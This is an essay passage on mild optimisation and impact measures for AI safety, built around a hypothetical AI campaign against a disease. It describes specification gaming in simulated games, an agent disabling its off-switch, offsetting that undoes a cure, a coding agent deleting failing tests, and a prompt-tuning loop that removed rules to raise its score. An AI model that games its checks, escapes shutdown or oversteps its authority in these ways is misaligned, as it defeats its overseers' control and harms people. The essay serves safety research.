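A maximiser would always choose the disastrous plan if it had the highest score. The quantilizer's bound holds even if nobody knows which plan is disastrous or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who searched the heap for the most extreme apple might pick the rotten one.

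In MIRI's medical example, a system told to reduce cancer could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, and its utility function might score that plan highly. Health officials almost never propose this, so a quantilizer based on their plans would almost never do it.

The same reasoning is also a reply to Armstrong's argument. If people rarely respond to a disease by building a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even though building one would raise its expected utility. This protection depends on which plans are ordinary. If the officials who supply the plans routinely delegate difficult work to powerful AI systems, delegation is an ordinary plan, and the quantilizer may delegate often.

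The rule can be approximated without listing every possible plan. *Explained simply: quantilizers* describes drawing $N$ plans from the ordinary range and taking the best. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its chance of being chosen is at most $N$ times its ordinary probability. Ten draws therefore give the same limit on harm as $q = 0.1$. According to the same discussion, developers who train language models on human feedback already add a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. Taylor added a proof that no other rule can offer a better guarantee if all a designer knows about the harm is that plans from the ordinary range cause little of it on average.

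### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The bound is only as good as the ordinary range of plans. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted range would come from. Records of earlier disease campaigns are an obvious source, but they include the leprosy campaign. If the utility function rewarded a short register of patients, a quantilizer would favour the plans that officials used to shorten theirs, such as ending household screening. Because these plans were common, the bound would hardly restrict them, though it would protect people much better from unusual plans.

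Quantilizers are also weaker when they make repeated choices. Suppose the system picks a plan separately for each of two districts, with $q = 0.1$, and every plan in the top tenth uses a large amount of a scarce drug. One such plan is harmless, but two would use up the region's supply. Officials choosing independently would pick two such plans about 1 time in 100. The quantilizer does so every time, which makes the harm 100 times as likely, compared with at most 10 times for a single choice. If there were six districts and the harm occurred only when all six got such a plan, it could be a million times as likely.

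Picking one plan for all the districts together keeps the factor at 10. But for a campaign that lasts years, this means deciding at the start what to do after every possible trial result, and the number of such plans grows enormously with each added decision.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. This is partly because the bound limits only harm and doesn't account for the benefits that may have offset it. Suppose officials' plans affect the region's economy in ways the utility function omits, causing 50 deaths on average but preventing 50 others, so that they do no harm overall. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could cause up to 500 deaths on average, prevent none, and still be within the bound.

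Goals that ordinary plans almost never reach are especially difficult. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer whose ordinary range is what a good person would do. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in that range.

Curing D may well be a goal of this kind, because D has no reliable treatment at first. If one ordinary plan in a million leads to a cure, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ finds a cure once in 100,000 attempts. To make success nearly certain, $q$ would have to be one in a million. The bound would then allow disaster to be up to a million times as likely as with an ordinary plan. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster is above 1, so it doesn't limit the risk.

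*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model for the plans of an unusually capable person, which should make good plans less rare. But people have less experience with such plans, and so less reason to trust them. A designer might do better to separate discovering a drug from delivering it. A quantilizer could help deliver a known drug to a million people, because ordinary plans do that kind of work well, but it is less suited to discovering the drug.

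### Quantilizers in simulated games

The most direct test of the idea comes from Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Carey set up three simulated games in which the agent received a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finishing line quickly, but its score rewarded being as far to the right as possible.
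- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the score didn't penalise the trick.

People had played the games hundreds or thousands of times, and Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed score. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the best half, quarter, tenth or hundredth, then compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the recordings and with one that maximised the flawed score.

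The maximiser exploited the score in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in every game by the designer's real standard, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, only the quantilizer that imitated the best 1% of the recordings clearly beat plain imitation.

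In Carey's theory, a quantilizer has the best guarantee when the stated score may overrate a plan by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score may underrate plans by any amount but overrate them only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising the score. If it may be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. Of the three games, only pinball met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because the trick could only make the real result worse than the score. Yet quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. Carey points out that a trained system only approximates a true quantilizer, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

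The guarantee also requires people to demonstrate whatever the score leaves out. If the score for D omits patients' consent, the recorded campaigns must be ones in which doctors asked for it. Carey also shows that adding the score to a reward for imitation is not an adequate substitute, because a high enough score can outweigh any departure from what people did in a weighted sum, so the possible loss has no limit.

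Training a quantilizer for a job on the scale of D would be far harder. Researchers writing in Forethought's newsletter describe training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Aiming for a target value

A satisficer can become a maximiser because the highest possible score always meets its minimum. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers adding an upper limit to the rule. An agent whose chance of success must lie between 94% and 96% can't simply hand control to a maximiser, because the maximiser would push the chance above 96%.

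*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach into a planning method. The agent's task is to make an average result equal a target, called an aspiration, or fall within a target range.

If no single plan has exactly the right value, the system can choose at random between one that is too low and one that is too high. Suppose the target is a 95% chance of curing D, and the available plans have chances of 80% and 99%. If the system chooses the better plan with probability $p$, it needs

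$$0.99p + 0.80(1-p) = 0.95,$$

which gives $p = 0.15/0.19$, or about 79%. It would choose the worse plan the other 21% of the time.

This would be hard to defend to patients if both plans had the same costs and risks. Schmidtz's objection to the house-seller who takes the lower of two offers also applies here. A range from 95% to 99% avoids this problem because the system could then choose the 99% plan.

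A target also doesn't rule out drastic plans. The system could reach 95% on average by choosing plan C, the seizure of the hospitals, about 75% of the time and the 80% plan otherwise. Armstrong identifies this as the main failure of agents that aim for a range, because they may combine an extreme plan with a deliberately poor one.

#### Passing the target from one step to the next

A real campaign consists of many decisions, and the system learns more after each. The method of Dima and colleagues adjusts the target as the campaign proceeds. Suppose the system starts a testing campaign, and the public is equally likely to respond well or badly. The table shows the lowest and highest chances of success that the system could then produce.

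| Public response | Lowest chance | Highest chance | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 99% | 97.5% |
| Bad | 70% | 97% | 92.5% |
| Average | 80% | 98% | 95% |

The original target of 95% lies five-sixths of the way from 80% to 98%. The system sets each new target five-sixths of the way along its new range, and the average of the two new targets is exactly 95%. It repeats this at every step. Dima and colleagues prove that the result meets the target on average if the system's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

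The guarantee holds only on average, as judged on the day the campaign begins. If the public then responds badly, the system aims for 92.5% even though it could reach 97%, and people living through that case may reasonably want it to try harder.

Averages can also conceal extremes. A target of 100 remaining cases allows a plan with a 90% chance of leaving none and a 10% chance of leaving 1,000. The method can deal with this by tracking several quantities at once. A designer can set a minimum probability for each wanted event and a maximum for each unwanted one. For D, the target might be:

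- at least a 95% chance that D is gone
- at most a 1% chance that the treatment kills more than ten people
- at most a 0.1% chance that the system takes control of a hospital without permission.

This is close to a usable completion criterion. It also blocks the combination of plan C with a poor plan, since the system could choose C at most one time in 1,000. But the designer has to anticipate each unwanted event, as with Soares's penalties for the broomstick.

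Many actions usually meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues want designers to use this freedom to make the system safer. The system might choose at random among adequate actions, on the grounds that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. It might also stay close to what people normally do. Dima and colleagues advise against simply maximising a safety score, because that could bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid.

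#### Oddities and evidence

An agent with a target may need circular preferences to meet it. Armstrong describes an agent that must keep its expected score between 4 and 6. It has three options, worth 0, 5 and 10, but one is removed at random before it chooses. If the agent picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, its average is exactly 5. No consistent ranking of the options would meet the target. The circular preferences prove that the agent isn't secretly a maximiser, but they also make it harder to predict. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects that such an agent would usually turn itself into something else.

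Another oddity is that a system that must keep its estimate for D near 95% has a reason to refuse a decisive test. In the same discussion, Armstrong imagines someone who wants to hold a belief with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, and who therefore does better not to watch a video that would settle the matter. The method of Dima and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because its target changes with new evidence, as in the example of the testing campaign.

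The practical evidence for the method is still thin. Dima and colleagues ran it on small, randomly generated decision problems with two actions at each step. They found that the calculation needed to get started grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities tracked. They also report promising early results for a version that learns by trial and error with a single quantity. None of this tests whether such an agent would behave safely in a complicated job. The guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on experiments, but no system will have a perfect model of P.

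### Utilities that flatten or peak

A designer can also keep the maximiser's rule and change the shape of the utility function. With a concave utility function, each further gain adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of patients cured, the first 100 cures add 10 units and the next 100 add only about 4.

Scoring a plan by the square root of the number of patients cured makes the system more cautious about gambles. Suppose one plan is sure to cure 400 patients and another has an even chance of curing 1,000 or none. If the system counts patients directly, it chooses the gamble, which cures 500 on average. With square roots, the sure plan scores 20 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8, so the system chooses the sure plan.

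It also encourages balance between goals. Suppose the system divides 100 nurses between D and the maternity wards, and a nurse working on D counts for 10% more. If the benefits simply add up, the system sends all 100 to work on D. If it maximises

$$1.1\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100 - x},$$

where $x$ is the number of nurses working on D, it sends 55 to D and 45 to the maternity wards.

Forethought's researchers propose giving AI systems this kind of risk aversion, and they point out that it is compatible with maximising expected utility. The square root never stops rising, so the system never has a reason to stop unless effort counts against the plan. The shape also makes no difference to a goal that the system either meets or misses, because the system still prefers the plan with the highest chance of success. A concave function therefore helps when the goal is a share or a quantity, but it doesn't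 stop the system from pursuing the last 0.01% chance of success.

A homeostatic utility function has a peak, or a range that counts as best, with lower values on either side. The name comes from the way a body keeps its temperature steady. For D, the designer might want about 10,000 tests a month in P and write

$$U = -(x - 10{,}000)^2,$$

where $x$ is the number of tests. Doing 12,000 is then as bad as doing 8,000. A capped utility function makes extra tests worthless, whereas this one makes them harmful, so the system has a positive reason not to test everyone every month.

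Unfortunately, uncertainty brings back some of the endless effort. For any quantity $x$ with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how widely it might vary), the expected utility is

$$E[U] = -(\mu - 10{,}000)^2 - \sigma^2.$$

Even when the average is exactly right, the system can gain by reducing the variance, for example by repeatedly checking its count of tests. The 32 paperclips example has the same problem. Making every value between 9,000 and 11,000 equally good removes most of this incentive, though a small chance of falling outside the range would remain.

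In this example, homeostatic goals suit the means better than the end, because there can be too many tests or too much of a drug but never too few cases of D. The designer also has to choose the target well. If an outbreak required 50,000 tests a month, a system with the function above would resist doing them. Getting a trained system to respect such targets is a separate problem, and language models given homeostatic goals in simulations have sometimes started maximising instead.

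### The cost of holding back

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's researchers discuss satisficers and quantilizers among several ways to limit how hard a system optimises. They think such rules would greatly reduce performance because they restrict the system's planning and execution uniformly, and they don't expect the benefits to justify the loss. They add that nobody had tested most of these methods in the most advanced AI systems.

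The calculation for a goal that ordinary plans rarely reach supports them. A quantilizer cautious enough to be safe would almost never find a treatment for D. Caution reduces performance much less on tasks where ordinary work is nearly good enough, such as distributing a drug. A designer could also apply the limit to only some of a system's decisions. Taylor proposed a version of the quantilizer that has to keep its impact low only within a restricted domain, so the system might be cautious when dealing with hospitals but optimize fully when working on the chemistry.

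DeepMind's researchers were more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. In their example, a coding agent trained to write tests and code together could learn to write tests that its own code would easily pass, so developers don't train it on both together. Because training that ignores long-term results could produce a system that can't plan ahead, an overseer rewards each step according to whether it looks like good reasoning. The researchers cite experiments in which this approach prevented language-model agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps.

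For D, health officials might reward the system for each month's plan when they review it, and never for the number of cases reported years later. Training would then give the system no incentive to get clinics to stop looking for cases. But the officials would have to judge the plans well, and monthly reviews bring back much of the burden on people that Christiano objected to.

A system that follows any of these rules perfectly might still choose a harmful plan. Arbital notes that a plan can be mild, meaning that the system didn't search very hard for it, and still do enormous damage. A 95.5% plan that relies on compulsory treatment would satisfy the 95% rule. If officials in P have often used compulsory treatment, a quantilizer based on their plans might well select that plan too. Arbital therefore recommends combining a mild decision rule with a separate limit on side effects. The mild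 rule would help the limit work, because a system that doesn't search for extremes is less likely to find a flaw in the limit.

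## Limiting the means, the effort and the side effects

A mild decision rule doesn't exclude harmful plans, so the designer also has to limit the means. The goal "Nobody in P carries D" describes only the final state of P, which could be reached in terrible ways. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that even the goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient.

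### Forbidding harmful means one by one

The obvious remedy is to add a rule against each harmful route, but closing one route leaves others open.

| Rules so far | A plan that still meets the goal |
|---|---|
| None | Kill everyone who carries D |
| Kill nobody | Deport the carriers, or leave them to die untreated |
| Also treat every carrier, and deport nobody | Treat people by force |
| Also get each person's consent | Hide the drug's risks, or get employers to dismiss anyone who refuses it |
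| Also explain the risks, and put no pressure on anyone | Run dangerous drug trials on people outside P |

The last plan resembles Russell's example of a system that gives people tumours to speed up its trials. The rules can also make the goal impossible to achieve. If one carrier refuses treatment, a system that respects refusals can't bring about a P in which nobody carries D. The designer then has to relax the end state, perhaps to "every carrier has had an offer of treatment, and nobody has caught D for 36 months".

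Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the list has to grow with the system's power, because a more capable system has more ways to affect the world. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thinks there is very little chance that anyone can state their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He illustrates the difficulty with stories in which people use a genie's third wish to undo the first two.

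Some rules on the list are vague. "Put no pressure on anyone" might or might not forbid paying people to take a test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if it is too likely to break the rules under any plausible reading. The guardrail would stop the payments until someone clarified the rule, but it can't supply a rule that nobody thought of.

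A system could also learn what to avoid. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) had an agent learn a separate penalty for harmful side effects, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). Russell prefers a system that is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of this. Such a system generally leaves alone anything whose value it doesn't know. Both approaches depend on how well what the system learns carries over to new situations, and a campaign against D would produce many.

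### Penalising change in general

Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to discourage large changes of every kind, so that nobody has to list the bad ones. This requires an impact measure, which is a score for how much a plan changes the world beyond its task. The system's utility function becomes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the utility from the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein want $u$ to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, since otherwise a big enough gain could justify any impact. Their method therefore needs a satiable goal.

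They measure impact against the world in which nobody switched the AI on. The two worlds will always differ, because any action moves atoms. So they describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and ignore everything else. They hope that no system could take over the world without changing some of these facts.

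They also compare probabilities instead of actual results. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election partly because of the apricots. This shouldn't count as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. One of their formulas is

$$R = \max_w \left| \Pr(V_w \mid \text{AI on}) - \Pr(V_w \mid \text{AI off}) \right|,$$

where $V_w$ is a complete list of values for the chosen facts. The impact is the biggest change that the AI makes to the probability of any one list.

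A penalty on change can also miss serious harms. A trial that kills one volunteer hardly affects air pressure or share prices, so it might count as a tiny impact, whereas a simple rule against lethal trials would forbid it. The penalty also applies to good changes. A designer therefore has reason to use both rules for foreseeable harms and a penalty for the rest.

### Exempting the cure

Curing a population is itself a large change, and penalising that change can make the system behave worse. In the discussion of satisficing, plan A was to search P for infections for 24 more months, and plan C was to seize every hospital. Suppose the description of P records only whether D is gone and whether the hospitals are still independent.

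| State of P | AI off | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D present, hospitals independent | 99% | 4.5% | about 0% |
| D gone, hospitals independent | 1% | 95.5% | 0% |
| D gone, hospitals seized | 0% | 0% | about 100% |

The formula gives plan A an impact of 0.945 and plan C an impact of about 1. With $\mu = 0.5$, plan A scores 0.955 − 0.4725 = 0.4825 and plan C scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the system seizes the hospitals. The cure alone brings the penalty close to its maximum, so the seizure adds almost nothing to it.

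Armstrong and Levinstein propose two kinds of exemption. One leaves the content of the system's message out of the penalty. For D, the message might be the recipe for a drug. The system could report the recipe without penalty but would still be penalized for any other influence on the world. They acknowledge that the message itself could be very dangerous, since the penalty doesn't cover it.

Under their other exemption, the penalty compares only worlds in which the task has succeeded. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and if its owners' fortune grows tenfold within a year, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares the world where the AI was on and the owners made the announcement with the world where it was off and they made the same announcement after a lucky guess.

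For D, the comparison would be between worlds where D is gone. The hospitals in such a world are independent both without the AI and under plan A, so plan A's impact falls to 0 and its score rises to 0.955. Plan C still has an impact of 1 and a score of about 0.5, so the system now chooses plan A. This exemption also covers the ordinary consequences of a cure, such as empty wards and longer lives, because these would also occur in a world where D disappeared by luck.

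The method works best when success without the AI is reasonably likely. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI to a "probability pump", which raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway. D has no reliable treatment at first, so it may have only one chance in a million of disappearing by itself. The most likely way for that to happen might be a worse epidemic that kills all the carriers. The comparison world would then include their deaths, so the system would incur no penalty for causing them. The designer should therefore count a world as a success only if the patients have recovered.

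A stranger proposal from the same paper splits a big job between two AIs. In its example, people want to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and one AI works out the horizontal coordinate while the other works out the vertical. Each AI's goal covers only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so the AI's own answer has almost no impact, but together the two answers save the planet. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other, which two systems treating patients all over P could hardly avoid.

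### Measuring the loss of options

Later researchers replaced the billions of facts with a measure of which options an action closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, average the loss over all possible states of the world:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b, s) - \rho(c, s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state it is compared with, $S$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(x, s)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. In the simplest version, $\rho$ is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

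For example, suppose P has three hospitals, each either open or permanently closed. There are then eight possible states, and all eight are reachable while every hospital is open.

| Hospitals closed for good | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for being unable to return to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 1 |

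The last column shows an older measure, which records only whether the agent can undo its actions. Under that measure, an agent that has closed one hospital incurs no further penalty for closing the other two. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising, but the third hospital adds only 0.125, although its closure would hurt patients most. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. This would help here, but designers would again have to do some of the work of specifying values.

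Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to its task and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them. If $r(s,a)$ is the task's reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent receives

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

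$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking the action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some invented scores for the two plans show how it works:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen newborns | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Develop an influenza vaccine | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Run an ambulance service | 5 | 5 | 8 |
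| Total change ÷ 25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Plan A ties up a few nurses, so its penalty is small. With $\lambda = 1$, it scores 0.955 − 0.04 = 0.915, while plan C scores about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Plan C's penalty is large because owning every hospital would help the system with all three goals, and the method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A measure that counted only losses would give plan C no penalty. *Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of the field, notes that an agent of this kind has a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

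The measure detects only changes that affect the auxiliary goals, so a drug that damaged 50 patients' livers might not change any of the three scores. Penalising gains also has a drawback, since a cheap new laboratory method would count against the system by making it better at many things.

### Results in simulated worlds

Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' rooms, an agent could reach its goal by pushing a box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, or by taking a slightly longer path. Agents with the older measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents with either of the newer measures took the longer path.

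Turner and colleagues tested agents in five rooms, each with a different way to go wrong, such as bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An agent without a penalty behaved well in two of them. The version of relative reachability they tested succeeded in three, and the full version of attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five. They attribute the gap mostly to details of how the penalties compare states, and expect that relative reachability would also succeed in all five if it used the same details.

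The off-switch test shows why the penalty should count gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage escape. The full version does, but a simpler version, which learned by trial and error without a model of what would happen later, disabled the switch.

Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary goals in these tests, but found that five were enough to prevent side effects. Damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so protecting random ones also protects some that nobody mentioned. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random goal could be enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated environments.

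All these results depend on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. When Turner and colleagues set it above 1, the agent never finished by reaching its goal, and when they set it low, side effects began to appear. They suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and thought it unsafe, because a designer might lower the penalty a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction might skip useful work and lead to dangerous behaviour. Such a mistake is harmless in a gridworld, so the experiments can't settle how wide the safe range would be for a system in P.

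Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength automatically, raising it after each bad outcome and lowering it after good ones. This kept language-model agents close to a chosen rate of violations in coding tasks and text-based games. The method suits a long series of small decisions, such as how to schedule clinic visits, better than a single decision to release a drug.

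### How a penalty can reward undoing the cure

An impact measure also needs a baseline, and the obvious choices give the system bad incentives. If the baseline is P as it was on the first day, the system has a reason to prevent every later change, including changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that used the starting state as the baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. In P, the same baseline would give the system a reason to stop people from having children or moving house.

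Comparing P with the world without the AI, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, removes that incentive but creates another, to undo the result after collecting the reward. In a second simulation, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as an impact for as long as it stayed intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

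A system in P could do the same with D. Suppose it earns 100 points if D is gone on 1 January and loses one point for every month in which P differs from how it would have been without the system. If D stays away for ten years, the system ends with 100 − 120 = −20 points. If it brings D back after one month, it ends with 99.

Exempting the number of cases from the penalty isn't enough to prevent this. If D used to kill 300 people a year, the cure saves 300 people a year who would have died without the AI. They work, vote and have children, and all of that counts as impact. The system could reduce its penalty by letting 300 other people die.

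Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Treating a patient then counts as an impact once, when it happens. Afterwards the patient would stay alive even if the system did nothing, so their survival adds no further penalty, but bringing D back would count as a new impact. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent left the rescued vase alone under every penalty with this baseline.

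Some harm takes time, so the system has to predict the later effects of its action and compare them with those of doing nothing. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt changes little at first, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for a small room. For a drug that damages the liver after ten years, the system would need to predict ten years ahead.

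Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if a patient halfway through a course of treatment would die without the remaining doses, a system that switched them to a lethal experimental drug would not appear to have made things worse. A better baseline would be for the health service to take over with its usual treatment, but someone would have to define this for each stage of the campaign.

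### Why zero impact is an endless aim

A penalty on impact can bring back the problem of the broomstick and the cauldron. Once the system has almost certainly cured D, the term $-\mu R$ still rewards it for reducing $R$, and it can nearly always reduce $R$ further. Arbital describes an agent that paints one car pink and then tries to lower the twentieth decimal place of its impact. In the discussion with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky warned that a naive version would end with the whole universe devoted to minimising "impact".

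Trying to minimise an AI's impact could itself do harm. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures counts an AI's impact as low if people in the future would need a great deal of evidence to tell that it had been on. A system trying to keep its impact low by this measure would have a reason to destroy the records of its campaign against the disease, which people would need if the disease came back.

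A designer can set a ceiling on impact instead of asking the system to minimise it. For D, any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and an impact below 0.05 might be acceptable. But a system that maximises its chance of success within this limit would still look for plans whose impact the measure underestimates. The mild decision rule that Arbital recommends alongside a limit on side effects therefore has to apply to the penalty as well as the goal.

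A ceiling on each system's impact doesn't limit their total impact. Twenty systems that each have an impact of 0.04 could together transform P. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch. They caution that designers stop patching when they can't think of any more objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

### Caps on time, money, computing and authority

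Caps are much easier to state than an impact measure. A cap is a limit the system may not exceed, unlike a penalty on effort, which the system can choose to incur. Each cap limits something different, and the system can stay within each one while other agents do the work.

| Cap | What it limits | How the work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the system acts | It leaves behind machines, contracts or standing orders that outlast it |
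| Money | What the system can buy | It persuades the health service to pay, or recruits volunteers |
| Computing | How many plans it can examine and how many copies of itself it can run | It gets another organisation's AI to do the planning |
| Authority | Which decisions and equipment it controls | It persuades an official who has the authority to act |

The first three caps limit the size of the effort but not the harm it can do. For example, the system could try to cure D by releasing a live vaccine that spreads from person to person. This might take an afternoon and cost a few thousand dollars, and it would treat a million people without their consent. Only a cap on authority would stop this plan, for example by denying the system access to live viruses and the power to approve their release. Limits on authority are therefore more useful than a small budget for preventing the most dangerous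 means.

The cap on authority is also the hardest to make complete, because giving advice is part of the system's job. If the health minister always approves the plans the system recommends, the system has the minister's powers in practice. An official's power to reject a plan limits the system only if the official understands the plan and has time to check it.

Delegation weakens all four caps. Arbital argues that building a second AI which optimises hard shouldn't count as a mild solution, however little effort it takes, but that building one as mild as the first might. The same principle can apply to caps: whoever works for the system inherits its limits and shares its budget. An order for D might include this clause:

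> The system may work until 31 December 2029 and may cause at most $40 million of spending, whoever pays. Any person, company or program that works at its request counts towards these limits and may do only what the system itself may do. Nothing it sets up may keep running after that date unless the health authority agrees in writing to take it over.

Under this clause, hiring a contractor for $30 million leaves $10 million for everything else, and a second AI has no more access to viruses than the first. But "at its request" doesn't cover people who act on a report the system publishes, and applying "whoever pays" requires estimating what the health service would have spent anyway. Arbital observes that even a thermostat is a small optimiser left in the environment. Banning all such devices would rule out the refrigerators that keep the vaccine cold, so the health authority has to decide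 which machines are simple enough to leave running.

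## How AI agents in use are told when to stop

Programmers already give AI systems tasks with written criteria for when to stop. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, so it can work for hours without further instructions. In spring 2026, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each gained a `/goal` command, which lets a user state a completion criterion and leave the agent to work towards it. Completion is unusually easy to check in software because a program can often test the work in seconds, but a campaign against D would have far fewer such tests.

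### Claude Code's evaluator

Without a goal, Claude Code stops when the working model judges that it has finished. A goal gives that judgement to an evaluator, which is a separate model, test or person that judges whether the work meets the completion criterion. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the loop:

1. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". The condition also serves as the first instruction.
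2. The agent works for one turn, which may include many edits and commands.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model.
4. That model returns a verdict and a short reason. After "not yet met", the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. After "met", the goal ends as achieved, and after "impossible", it ends as failed.

The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate. A good condition has one measurable end state, a stated way of checking it, and any constraints on what must not change. "All tests pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. But the agent could also meet this condition by deleting any tests that fail. The evaluator could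 reject this result only if the conversation showed the deletion and the condition prohibited it.

In *Practical Loop Engineering*, a programmer's account of running five to ten agents at a time, Osmani (2026) stresses that this evaluator doesn't assess whether the work is good. For example, an agent might report that a web page is fast enough after measuring it only on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones. Osmani has a second agent verify the first one's work. Users who want a firmer check can also write a script that applies fixed rules after every turn.

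A faulty evaluator does more damage when used in a loop than when used once. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score. One of the agent's jobs was to flag missing tax clauses, but a wrong label meant its correct flags counted as mistakes. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the work worse. Something similar could happen in Claude Code, because when the evaluator wrongly reports "not yet met", it also gives a reason, which the agent then acts on.

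Users can limit a goal by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. Claude Code also automatically halts the loop if the agent goes several turns without using any tool, and clears the goal if the user's credit runs out.

### Codex's six-part goals

OpenAI describes a Codex goal as a "completion contract" and recommends that it define six things. In its main example, the user wants to reduce an online checkout's p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to below 120 milliseconds.

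| Part | In the latency example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | p95 latency is below 120 ms |
| Verification | The checkout benchmark, a repeatable speed test |
| Constraints | The tests of correctness still pass |
| Boundaries | The agent uses only the checkout service, the benchmark's data and related tests |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, the agent records what it changed, what the benchmark showed and what to try next |
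| Blocked stop condition | If the benchmark can't run or no valid approach remains, the agent stops and reports its attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and what it needs |

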